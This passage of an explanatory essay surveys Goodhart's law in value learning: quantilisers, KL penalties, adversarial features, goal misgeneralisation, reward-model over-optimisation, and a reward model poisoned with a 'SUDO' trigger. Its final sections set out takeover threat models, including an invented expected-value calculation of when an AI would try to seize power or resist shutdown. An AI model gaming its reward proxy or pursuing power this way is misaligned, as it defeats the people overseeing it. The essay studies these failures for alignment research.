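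Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, using between 380 and 3,835 recorded human attempts per task. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, though the real aim was to stay up and move forward. Maximisers gamed the proxy in all three tasks, and the quantilisers outperformed them. The strictest quantiliser, with q = 0.01, also clearly outperformed imitating the humans on the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilisers had to estimate D from a limited number of recordings, which may partly explain these results.

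Quantilising each decision separately compounds the risk. With q = 0.1 and ten decisions, a particular harmful sequence can become 10^10 times as likely as under D. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes a kind of independence between the costs. A system that runs a care home for years might well do harm that builds up over many individually harmless steps.

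### A penalty for leaving the trusted policy

Developers who train language models on human feedback commonly use a penalty instead. They start from a trusted policy D, usually the model as it was before this stage of training, and look for a new policy P that maximises

average proxy score under P − β × KL(P‖D), where KL(P‖D) = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/D(a)).

The sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is 0 when P and D are the same and grows as P gives more probability to actions that are rare under D. β sets how heavily divergence is penalised. For a fixed β, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to its probability under D times e^(U/β), where U is the action's proxy score.

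*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) studies optimisers of this kind, which it calls Boltzmann optimisers, with an "optimising power" that corresponds to 1/β. In its four-state example, a power of 1 makes the two best states more likely, while a power of 10 makes only the best state more likely.

We can compare the two methods using the earlier choice between family visits, better meals and smile-fixing injections. Injections had the highest learned score, C, but a reflective score, H, of only 0.05. Suppose D assigns probability 0.5 to visits, 0.499 to meals and 0.001 to injections.

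| Policy | Chance of injections | Average H |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy D | 0.1% | 0.749 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.799 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.01 | 10% | 0.725 |
| Penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.8% | 0.767 |
| Penalty, β = 0.05 | 5% | 0.751 |
| Penalty, β = 0.01 | over 99.9% | 0.050 |

Both methods improve on D when developers apply them gently, but make things worse when applied too strongly. Choosing q or β is hard because the average of C keeps rising as either one shrinks, so developers can't tell from the learned score that H has started to fall. They would need some other evidence about H to know where to stop.

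Distance from a trusted policy is also an unreliable warning. Pan and colleagues built detectors that compared an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent, and measured how often each detector ranked a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one. Random guessing would score 50%. On the motorway task where cars stopped on the slip road, the detector based on average Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is related to KL divergence, scored 52.7%. Other detectors did better on that task, but every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

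### Heavy-tailed errors

The smile score's noise was normally distributed, so very large errors practically never occurred. Rare but huge errors can ruin a proxy even when nobody intervenes. A camera fault might, for example, affect one photograph in 1,000 and add a random amount between 50 and 150 to m. A test on 300 photographs would miss the fault about three times in four, and the result would then be the same 99% as before. But the more photographs the managers search, the more likely they are to pick a faulty one. With the fault, the best of 100 has an average w of about 2.3, the best of 1,000 about 1.2, and the best of 10,000 close to 0. Without it, these figures would be 2.5, 3.2 and 3.8.

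*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus an error. When the error is normally distributed, the paper finds only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that extreme values are more common, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top values of the measure.

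Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can fail when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. In this failure, which they call catastrophic Goodhart, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small divergence from D, but no more true utility than D.

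The construction takes the outputs that score above some level t and raises their total probability to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average score, whatever t is. Suppose that under D the chance of scoring above t is 1/t³, and let c = 10. With t = 1,000, the new policy produces such an output once in 100 tries, compared with once in a billion under D, and the divergence is about 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, it does so once in 100,000 tries, and the divergence is only about 0.0003. The average score rises by at least about 10 in both cases. The new policy still behaves like D nearly all the time, so the residents, or the users, get almost nothing from the extra score. For a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the divergence is instead roughly ct/2, so it grows as the outputs become rarer and more extreme.

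A KL penalty limits only an average, so an output can become millions of times more likely while adding little to the penalty, provided it remains rare. A quantiliser instead caps how much more likely each action can become.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true utility, and the true utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the average true utility grow without limit. To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. One reward model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one they found 1% of the time would diverge from the original by 13.35 and gain only about 0.026 in average score. This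 is fair evidence that the catastrophic case did not apply to those models, but they tested only two, one small and one medium-sized, and no search can cover the more than 10^2000 possible strings.

Even in the heavy-tailed case, training may not find the catastrophic policies, because other policies also score highly. Capping the reward would rule out the catastrophic policies, but Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

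The weaker part of the reassuring result is its assumption of independence, which Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate. They give an example where the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true utility. True utility is normally distributed, and the score is exact except for middling outputs, those within one standard deviation of the average, where the error has a standard deviation of 2. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from middling outputs with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores cannot raise the average true utility without limit. The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is actually 1 standard deviation above the average, because the best of the middling outputs need the smallest errors to reach a high score. The care home example is worse, because the act that creates the error also lowers well-being. A system could ask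 the nurses before it fixed anyone's face, but neither a quantiliser nor a KL penalty requires this.

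## Evidence from trained models

Some of the earliest evidence that networks rely on patterns people overlook comes from image classifiers. Someone who knows a classifier's weights can alter a photograph of a dog so slightly that nobody sees the difference, yet the classifier will label it a cat. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example, and for years they tended to treat these as malfunctions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many adversarial examples work because the classifier has learned patterns that predict the correct label but that people cannot see.

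### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Suppose a classifier has to separate dogs, with label y = +1, from cats, with label y = −1. Let f(x) be a feature's value for image x, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Ilyas and colleagues define three properties:

- A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so that it tends to be high for dogs and low for cats.
- A useful feature is robust if the average stays above zero when an opponent picks the worst possible change to each image from an allowed set, such as all changes below a certain size.
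- A feature is useful but non-robust if it predicts the label on ordinary images and the opponent can push the average below zero.

An invented example shows how a tiny change can do this. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, stores each photograph as 3,072 numbers, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a feature f(x) adds up these numbers with weights of +0.02 or −0.02, and the average of y·f(x) is 0.5. An opponent who moves every number by 0.01 in the direction that lowers y·f(x) reduces it by 3,072 × 0.02 × 0.01, or about 0.61. The average falls to −0.11, although each number has moved by only 1% of its range.

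### The relabelled dataset

To test whether non-robust features were useful by themselves, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong to people. They took an image of, for example, a dog and chose a different target class, such as "frog". They then altered the image very slightly until an ordinary classifier classified it as a frog, and stored it with the label "frog", although people still see a dog. They trained a new classifier only on these altered images and tested it on normal photographs with normal labels.

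With randomly chosen target classes, the new classifier got 63.3% of the normal CIFAR-10 test images right. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, accuracy was 87.9%, compared with 96.6% with training on the original data.

A second version assigned labels by a fixed rule, so every dog, for example, was labelled "frog". This is a harder test because the visible shapes now predict the training labels perfectly, so a classifier that learned only from shapes would call every normal dog a frog. The new classifier still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the restricted ImageNet, so it must have learned a good deal from the invisible changes.

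Different networks also seem to pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by adversarial examples made for the original network. In value learning, checking one network against others may therefore miss errors, because networks can agree when they share a feature that people don't use.

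The experiment shows that a classifier can reach moderate accuracy using only non-robust features, but not how heavily an ordinary classifier depends on them when it can also use visible shapes.

### What later work disputed

Some adversarial examples use no such feature. Preetum Nakkiran constructed examples that fool one network but not others, and found that they could not be used to train a good classifier. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call such examples "adversarial bugs". They reproduced the relabelling result, then tried to tell the two kinds of example apart by training four more copies of each network they attacked, from different random starting weights. They counted an altered image as using a feature of the data if it also changed the copies' outputs, and as exploiting a flaw in the attacked network if the copies' outputs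 hardly changed.

On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of the weakest attacks relied on bugs, while most stronger attacks used features of the data. The bugs were also fragile. Small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes restored the original label in about 86% of the examples built not to transfer, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label about 95% of the time after the same changes.

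Ilyas and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, filtering the images to keep only the features that a robust network uses. They reported that ordinary training on the filtered images produced a fairly robust classifier. Crawford and colleagues found much less robustness. Under one standard strength of attack, a network trained normally on the filtered images was 2.0% accurate, compared with 61.6% for a network trained on deliberately altered images. They also found that the filtered images still contained non-robust features.

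Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned whether non-robust features are generally useful. They trained networks with several methods on images containing only non-robust features, then divided each accuracy by the same method's accuracy with the full images. On Tiny-ImageNet the ratio was 0.645 for training with labels, 0.141 for a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, and 0.074 for contrastive learning, which learns to match altered versions of one image. The corresponding ratios for robust features were 0.880, 0.861 and 0.775. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. Reward models do learn from labels, where the shortcuts worked best, but developers usually build them from language models that first learned to predict unlabelled text, so it is unclear whether the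 result makes such shortcuts more or less likely in learned values.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes a rival explanation of the relabelled dataset. It attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by letting their directions overlap. The overlaps do little harm as long as few features are active at once. But if a "cat" feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, an attacker who raises each of those by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 to "cat". The paper proposes that the relabelled images teach a new network something because the attack activates combinations of features that are useful in themselves.

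Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 units. More superposition made these networks easier to attack, and training against attacks reduced superposition. In real image classifiers they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a network's internal activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. It reconstructed the activity of classifiers trained against attacks more accurately than that of ordinary ones. These results are good evidence that superposition contributes to the problem in small networks but, as Gorton and Lewis acknowledge, weaker evidence about how much it contributes in large ones.

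### The agent that went right

An agent can also learn a predictive feature that is visible to people. The main example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) is the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward.

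The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A script that only moved and jumped to the right got the coin 55.50% of the time by happening to bump into it. The difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

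When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the tests.

They also looked at the agent's critic, which predicts future reward. Across 950 images, the critic's predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, so an agent following the critic would have stopped there, but the agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. One training run had therefore produced two different proxies, "be at the wall" in the critic and "go right" in the part that chooses actions. Someone who inspected only the critic would have misjudged what the agent would do.

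In another test, an agent had learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour over shape. The training reward did not specify which of the two mattered, so this behaviour can't be called a mistake without first deciding whether the goal was the colour or the shape.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

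In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define the term for any learning system. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in a new setting, the system has the abilities needed for the intended goal but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. A system counts as having an ability if a little further tuning would bring it out. The definition sets no conditions on what the system represents internally.

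One of their agents collected apples in a small grid while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, some of which included time without monsters, did not have this problem.

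Another example used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt contained ten examples of arithmetic expressions with two unknown letters, where the model had to ask for each letter's value before answering. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to ask a question before answering.

In a third case, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it often had a partner that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that always visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and did much worse than a random agent. It kept following the partner even though it could observe the negative rewards it was receiving.

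Shah and colleagues say that they designed many of their examples to produce the effect, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens. The agent that followed its partner is better evidence, because nobody set out to produce that failure. The researchers are unsure whether their remaining example, in which the language model InstructGPT gave advice on shoplifting, shows the effect. The model may have learned to be informative even when the answer does harm. But its raters were told to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the model learned behaviour that their labels rewarded.

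### Over-optimisation curves

These agents trained on a correct reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, measured what happens when a system maximises a learned one. Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judges. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimised answers for a proxy's score and scored those answers with the gold model.

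The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, and let R be the gain in gold score. The curves that fitted the data were

R(d) = d(α − βd) for choosing the best of n answers,

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Roughly speaking, α describes how fast the score improves at the start and β how strongly the proxy's errors build up. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at zero at twice that distance. The second is back at zero at e times the distance of its peak, or about 2.7 times.

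With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first curve peaks at d = 2. The KL divergence for the best of n answers is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. The gain would fall to zero at about 24 million answers. Larger proxy models gave higher peaks. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the original policy, which fits the doubts about such penalties in the theory of Goodhart's law.

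The weak point of this method is that the gold model is also a network. If different networks tend to learn similar non-robust features, the gold model and the proxy may share some that people would reject. The gold score would then be higher than a human rating, and human ratings could start to fall earlier in optimisation than the gold score does.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (May 2026) cites these curves when describing the usual remedies for bad reward models, more data and larger models. It argues that larger models can still learn brittle features. It tests reward models on fixed pairs of replies, without plotting new curves or training any system to raise a score, and suggests monitoring features during optimisation as future work.

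### Reward models that reverse their preferences

The study extends the idea of non-robust features from images to human judgements. Let h be the score people would give a reply and R the reward model's score. Rewording a better reply, w, and a worse one, l, gives w′ and l′. The rewording preserves meaning if the content stays the same and people still prefer the first reply, so that h(w′) > h(l′). The reward model is unstable on this pair if R(w) > R(l) but R(w′) < R(l′).

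The study measures how far each of the model's features separates the two replies, d_j = |f_j(w) − f_j(l)|. A feature is unstable if rewording changes the average of d_j by more than a chosen threshold. For example, if a feature separates the original replies by 0.1 on average and the reworded ones by 0.9, its change is 0.8. The parallel with images is loose because this definition doesn't test whether the feature predicts which reply people prefer.

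For the paraphrase test, the researchers calculated which five positions in each reply most affected the reward model's score, and had GPT-4o rewrite the text there without changing the meaning. They then recalculated the positions and repeated the step up to 15 times, stopping if the preference flipped. For the added-phrase test, they attached a warning to the better reply and praise to the worse one. In one pair, the better reply says the Declaration of Independence was signed on 2 August 1776, and the worse reply says 4 July. The reward model switched its preference to the worse reply after the researchers added a warning to the better reply that it might be harmful or misleading, and a note to the worse reply that it was helpful and safe.

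The study used 2,312 pairs from Anthropic HH, a set of human comparisons about harmlessness, and a second set built from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite false answers. It tried to flip a model's ranking only for pairs that the model had originally ranked correctly.

| Reward model | Dataset | Correct at first | Flipped by paraphrase | Flipped by added phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
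| Skywork 8B | Anthropic HH | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork 4B | Anthropic HH | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver 7B | Anthropic HH | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Poisoned 7B | Anthropic HH | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% |
| Skywork 8B | TruthfulQA | 28.4% | 63.1% | 85.0% |
| Skywork 4B | TruthfulQA | 28.4% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Beaver 7B | TruthfulQA | 14.4% | 60.0% | 99.4% |
| Poisoned 7B | TruthfulQA | 63.6% | 27.7% | 23.9% |

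Other researchers had poisoned the last model so that the word "SUDO" in a prompt would reverse its rankings. The word flipped 92.5% of the model's correct rankings on Anthropic HH and 96.9% on TruthfulQA.

The flip rates are high, but the first column makes them harder to interpret. Random guessing would rank half of the pairs correctly. On TruthfulQA, three of the models did far worse than that on the unaltered text, so their flip rates cover only the minority of pairs they ranked correctly. Beaver was barely above chance on Anthropic HH, and many of its correct rankings may have been lucky and narrow. The strongest evidence comes from the two Skywork models, which reversed between 33% and 41% of their correct rankings on Anthropic HH despite scoring 87.0% and 83.0% on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models.

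The study also reports no check by human raters that people's preferences stayed the same after the rewording. One paraphrase turned a gentle reply about drinking into one that opened with "Wow" and called alcohol the person's "go-to", and some raters might mind the change of tone. It is even less certain that preferences stayed the same when phrases were added, because someone who doesn't know when the Declaration was signed could sensibly distrust an answer that comes with a warning. The definition requires that h(w′) > h(l′), which the study assumes for these pairs.

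### Detecting and repairing the flips

To find the unstable features, the researchers passed the layer 12 activations of each reward model through a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. They averaged each feature over the words of a reply, then trained a small classifier to tell original pairs from reworded pairs that had flipped. For Skywork 8B on Anthropic HH, the classifier recognised paraphrased pairs with 94.6% accuracy, while one trained on the averaged raw activations got 50.9%, about chance. For added phrases, accuracy was 93.9% with the autoencoder features and 68.9% with the raw activations.

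The classifier may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style, though. Accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5% when Claude wrote the paraphrases, and from 93.9% to 83.1% when the added phrases used different vocabulary. Part of the advantage over raw activity could also come from the order of the calculation. The autoencoder picks out features word by word before averaging, whereas the raw activity is averaged directly. The study's extra comparisons don't separate this effect from the quality of the features.

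The study tried two repairs, neither of which retrains the reward model. The first finds the 200 features whose activity rises most after rewording and suppresses them. The second adds a correction to the score, learned from all the features and trained to restore the right order in reworded pairs while staying near zero on normal pairs. The following figures are for Skywork 8B on Anthropic HH, where every pair had flipped before the repair.

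| Kind of rewording | Restored by suppressing features | Restored by learned correction |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o | 29.5% | 20.5% |
| Paraphrases by Claude, not used in calibration | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Added phrases like those used in calibration | 25.2% | 81.3% |
| New added phrases | 30.7% | 68.7% |

The learned correction is the better repair overall. It kept 94% to 97% of the normal pairs in the right order, compared with 82% to 86% for suppression, and barely changed the RewardBench 2 score. Suppression cut the score of the 4-billion-parameter Skywork model from 83.0% to about 60%. But suppression worked much better against the planted trigger word, where it restored 95.1% of the pairs on Anthropic HH, while the learned correction restored only 21.3%.

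A control experiment on the poisoned model casts doubt on the explanation for paraphrases. Suppressing the selected 200 features restored 35.4% of the paraphrased pairs, and suppressing 200 random features restored 34.8%. For added phrases the figures were 50.4% and 27.0%, and for the trigger word 95.1% and 14.1%. So the selected features seem to cause the flips after a trigger word or phrase is added, but there is no good evidence that they do so after paraphrasing. The paraphrase search stopped as soon as the order reversed, which probably left many pairs so close to a tie that almost any disturbance would reverse some of them again.

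### Alien concepts and ordinary ones

Going right is an ordinary human concept, though it meets the three conditions for an alien concept if we treat it as the agent's idea of what earns reward. It fits the training levels, departs from the intended goal elsewhere, and leads the agent past the coin. But a person who had seen only the training levels might also have concluded that going right earns reward. People might have made similar inferences about following a partner, collecting shields, and choosing yellow things over diagonal ones. In each case, two human concepts fitted the data and the system acted on the one its designers hadn't intended.

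These experiments could hardly have found a goal that researchers cannot describe. To count a failure as goal misgeneralisation, researchers have to identify a goal that fits the behaviour, and they can only identify goals they can describe. A system that competently pursued any other goal would probably look broken to them. The absence of such goals from the experiments is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

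People can also fix a proxy more easily if they can name it. Someone who suspects that an agent is just going right can move the coin in a few levels, but nobody can think up counterexamples in this way to a pixel pattern they can't see. Training against attacks has a computer search for counterexamples instead, but only among the kinds of change that the developers allow.

Pixel patterns are the best candidates for features that match no human concept, though even they may be less strange than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, the network has a finer version of a human concept. On the superposition account, the network's individual features might all be ordinary, and adversarial attacks would exploit the interference between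 them. A score can be unsafe to maximise even if every feature behind it has a human name, because an optimiser searching for the highest "cat" score could still arrive at an image that looks nothing like a cat.

The reward models show a similar mixture. People also use praise and warnings as cues, so a model's reliance on them is a familiar kind of mistake. The trigger word follows a rule that people planted. The over-optimisation curves show that something in the proxy went wrong but not what, and at least one known cause, answer length, is easy to name. Paraphrases are the nearest equivalent of pixel patterns, because the reward model's preference depends on choices between synonyms that supposedly make no difference to readers. When researchers traced which words had activated the unstable features, the added phrases and the trigger word stood out, while the paraphrased replies showed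 only a diffuse pattern. That pattern could come from an alien feature of the text, or from small errors on pairs that the model could barely tell apart.

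## Whether a value learner should generalise as humans do

The CoinRun agent, which ran past the coin to the end of the level, had extended its goal in a way that fitted its training but not its designers' intentions. One might therefore require a value learner to extend its concepts to new cases as humans would. The argument for this requirement runs as follows:

1. Examples leave open how a concept applies to new cases.
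2. What people want in a new case depends on how they would, on reflection, extend the concept to it.
3. So a learner that extends the concept differently will sometimes pursue something that people don't want.
4. A strong optimiser seeks out the cases that score highest, and these often include cases where the two extensions differ.

If all this is right, a system that maximises a learned concept of contentment is safe only if that concept applies to new cases as the human concept would.

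The "grue" problem shows that examples don't determine how a concept applies to new cases. This is as true for children as for networks. A child hears adults apply the word "fair" to a few hundred cases, then uses it much as they do. Countless other concepts fit those cases, but the child doesn't adopt them, presumably because children have much the same needs, senses and feelings as the adults who teach them. A learner therefore needs suitable tendencies, which more examples alone will not supply.

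The claim about strong optimisers depends on what the system can do. The care-home system did no harm when its only options were family visits and better meals. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about what people want.

### Factual questions and the definition of death

That claim is easy to accept for a concept like contentment, which plainly involves people's values. Robert Miles's objection to ELK extends it to factual concepts, such as the location of a diamond. He credits conversations with Alex Flint, another alignment researcher, for the idea that people's values influence how they revise their ontology in strange situations. If this is right, a learner can't work out from factual questions alone how people will extend their concepts.

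The definition of death is a real example. Before hospitals had ventilators, a patient whose brain stopped working soon stopped breathing, and then the heart stopped too. Whether a patient was dead looked like a purely factual question. Ventilators could keep the heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped, so doctors had to decide whether such patients were dead. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that they were. Its reasons included the burden on families and hospitals, and the controversy over obtaining organs for transplants. If a system had been trained on every death recorded before 1940, "the heart has stopped for good" and "the brain has stopped for good" would have fitted the records about equally well, and the records would have contained nothing about organ transplants.

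This supports Miles and Flint, but it doesn't show that values shape every extension of a concept. When chemists discovered that diamonds are made of carbon, nobody had to decide again which objects were diamonds. Values seem to matter when features that used to occur together no longer do, and something important depends on which one people keep. A learner would need information about people's values to predict the outcome, but it wouldn't have to share them. Someone who thought organ transplants were wrong could still have predicted the committee's decision.

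### Concepts without a visible shape

Philosophers had an older dispute about whether an outsider could learn "thick" concepts such as courage, selfishness and cruelty, which both describe and evaluate. Non-cognitivists, who think that moral judgements express attitudes instead of stating facts, hold that a thick concept separates into a description and an attitude. If so, someone who did not mind cruelty at all could learn the description and use it to pick out new cruel acts. Croom sets out this view, which John McDowell attacked in 1981, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations*.

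Drawing on Wittgenstein's discussion of rules, McDowell replied that there may be no such description to learn. A pupil who has written 2, 4, 6, 8 could continue in any number of ways, and people agree on 10 because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. Cruel acts can be as physically different as a slap, a long silence, and a present chosen to remind someone of a loss. A person sees the similarity only by understanding why people mind such things. Philosophers call a concept "shapeless" if the things that fall under it have nothing in common that one could state without evaluating them.

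Shapelessness is compatible with the principle that two acts cannot differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some other way. Someone could in principle list every cruel act so far in physical terms, but the list would not help a person, or a network trained on it, to recognise the next one.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith answered this in 2000. People learn evaluative words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, largely in agreement with one another. They argued that nobody could explain this if the descriptions of those cases had no pattern in common, so there must be a pattern, even if it is too complicated to write down. Shapelessness is the view that there is no such pattern. Roberts (2011) argues in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that anyone who accepts it must also accept a radical form of holism, on which a feature that makes one act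 worse might make another better, and particularism, which denies that morality rests on general principles.

A defender of McDowell can say that human learners agree because they share reactions that pick out the similarity. This would explain their agreement without implying that there is a pattern an outsider could find. For machine learning, each position seems partly right. A human brain takes in sights and sounds and produces the verdict "cruel", so some function from physical inputs to verdicts exists, and a large enough network could approximate it. But many other functions fit any finite set of examples, and a learner without human reactions may settle on one of those. Whether training on human writing can make up for the missing reactions is an empirical question about which concepts models already hold.

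McDowell's argument also requires the learner only to understand the human outlook. A system might predict every human verdict on cruelty and still give them no weight when choosing what to do. A value learner therefore has to generalise well both in what it predicts and in what it pursues.

### Alien drives in a powerful system

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its central claim, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) reconstructs the part of the argument about alien motivation. In his reconstruction, training leaves an AI with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high reward. The world that would best satisfy those drives contains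 almost nothing that humans value, and a superintelligence could take over and create that world.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page of the book's online supplement, that present systems are helpful to most people most of the time. But they point out that an AI whose odd drives happened to make it helpful in typical conditions would behave the same way, so only unusual cases can distinguish it from an AI that really wants to help. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, they add that nearly every choice a superintelligence makes will be unusual, because it will have options that nobody has had before. They compare this to food, since almost everything people eat today is extreme by their ancestors' standards, and some of it, such as ice cream, did not exist until people had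 the technology to make it.

The same page quotes a more technical reason from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If an objective depends on only some of the variables that a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a system allocates 100 hours of staff time a day in a care home, and scores each hour of medical care at 3 and each hour of cleaning at 2. The score leaves out conversation with the residents, and the system assigns all 100 hours to medical care. If the score had diminishing returns, say 3√m + 2√c for m hours of medical care and c of cleaning, the best split would be about 69 hours of medical care and 31 of cleaning. Conversation would still get none, because it would take time from work that raises the score.

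Yudkowsky and Soares call this result certain for linear problems, which is too strong. The theorem they cite guarantees only that if such a problem has a best solution, at least one best solution lies at a corner of the permitted region. If volunteers provided the conversation in their own time, the amount of it wouldn't affect the score, and the system would have no reason to stop them. So the danger arises mainly when things people value compete with the objective for resources. If a superintelligence had a very ambitious objective, nearly everything people value might compete with it.

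### Rejecting dangerous options

Carlsmith, who has since joined the AI company Anthropic, accepts for the sake of argument that an AI maximising slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a nearly worthless world, and concludes that developers should not build such AIs. In Yudkowsky's terms, a "sovereign" AI wants exactly what people would want on reflection, so people could let it optimise the future even if they could not stop it. A "corrigible" AI has imperfect goals but is still safe. In most uses of the word, this is because it lets people correct it or shut it down. Carlsmith wants AIs that follow instructions and reject rogue options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power.

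The motive he has in mind resembles a person's refusal to lie, in that it concerns the action itself rather than the resulting state of the world. An honest person may refuse to tell one lie today even if refusing will lead them to tell five next year, whereas someone who wanted to minimise lies would tell it.

To see how human-like such a motive has to be, Carlsmith imagines two AIs. The first doesn't seize power because it values honesty. The second has a motive he calls "schmonesty", which leads to the same behaviour in training but departs from honesty in some other cases. The second AI is harder to predict but not necessarily unsafe, because the departures may never occur in a case that matters, or may be harmless when they do. Humans also differ in what they count as honest. Bob and Sally might disagree about whether some bizarre hypothetical act was honest, but someone who trusted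 Sally in an unusual situation could still reasonably trust Bob.

Carlsmith compares this with recognising cats. A classifier can identify cats in unfamiliar photographs even though adversarial examples show that its concept of a cat differs from the human one. Producing the most cat-like image possible would require a much closer match. He thinks rejecting rogue options is more like recognising cats, because the AI uses the concept as a filter and only needs an action that is honest enough, rather than the most honest one possible.

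He therefore thinks that writers on AI risk, who have argued that value is fragile, would also have to show that corrigibility is fragile, which he thinks nobody has done. Value is fragile if the best world by slightly wrong values would be worthless by the right ones. Corrigibility is fragile if a slight change in how an AI decides would probably lead it to seize power, even though its behaviour in training stayed the same.

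An AI with some desire for power may not act on it. Carlsmith says the outcome also depends on how well the AI can do without going rogue, how averse it is to rogue actions, and how much it would mind failing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that seizing power is worth 10 to an AI, a failed attempt is worth −5, and its aversion to trying subtracts 1 either way. With a 20% chance of success, an attempt is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 − 1 = −3, so the AI doesn't try. With a 99% chance, an attempt is worth about 8.9. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares usually assume something like the second case, and he hopes AIs of intermediate ability will be in the first.

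### Filters under search

A filter that makes few errors can still fail badly when an AI searches for the best plan that passes it. Suppose an AI has to make money for a company and uses schmonesty to reject dishonest plans. There are 1,000 dishonest plans that would earn more than any honest one, and schmonesty wrongly passes 1% of them. That error rate would be respectable for a classifier, but it lets about ten of the plans through, and if the AI chooses the most profitable plan that passes, it will choose one of those ten. Alignment researchers call this the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy.

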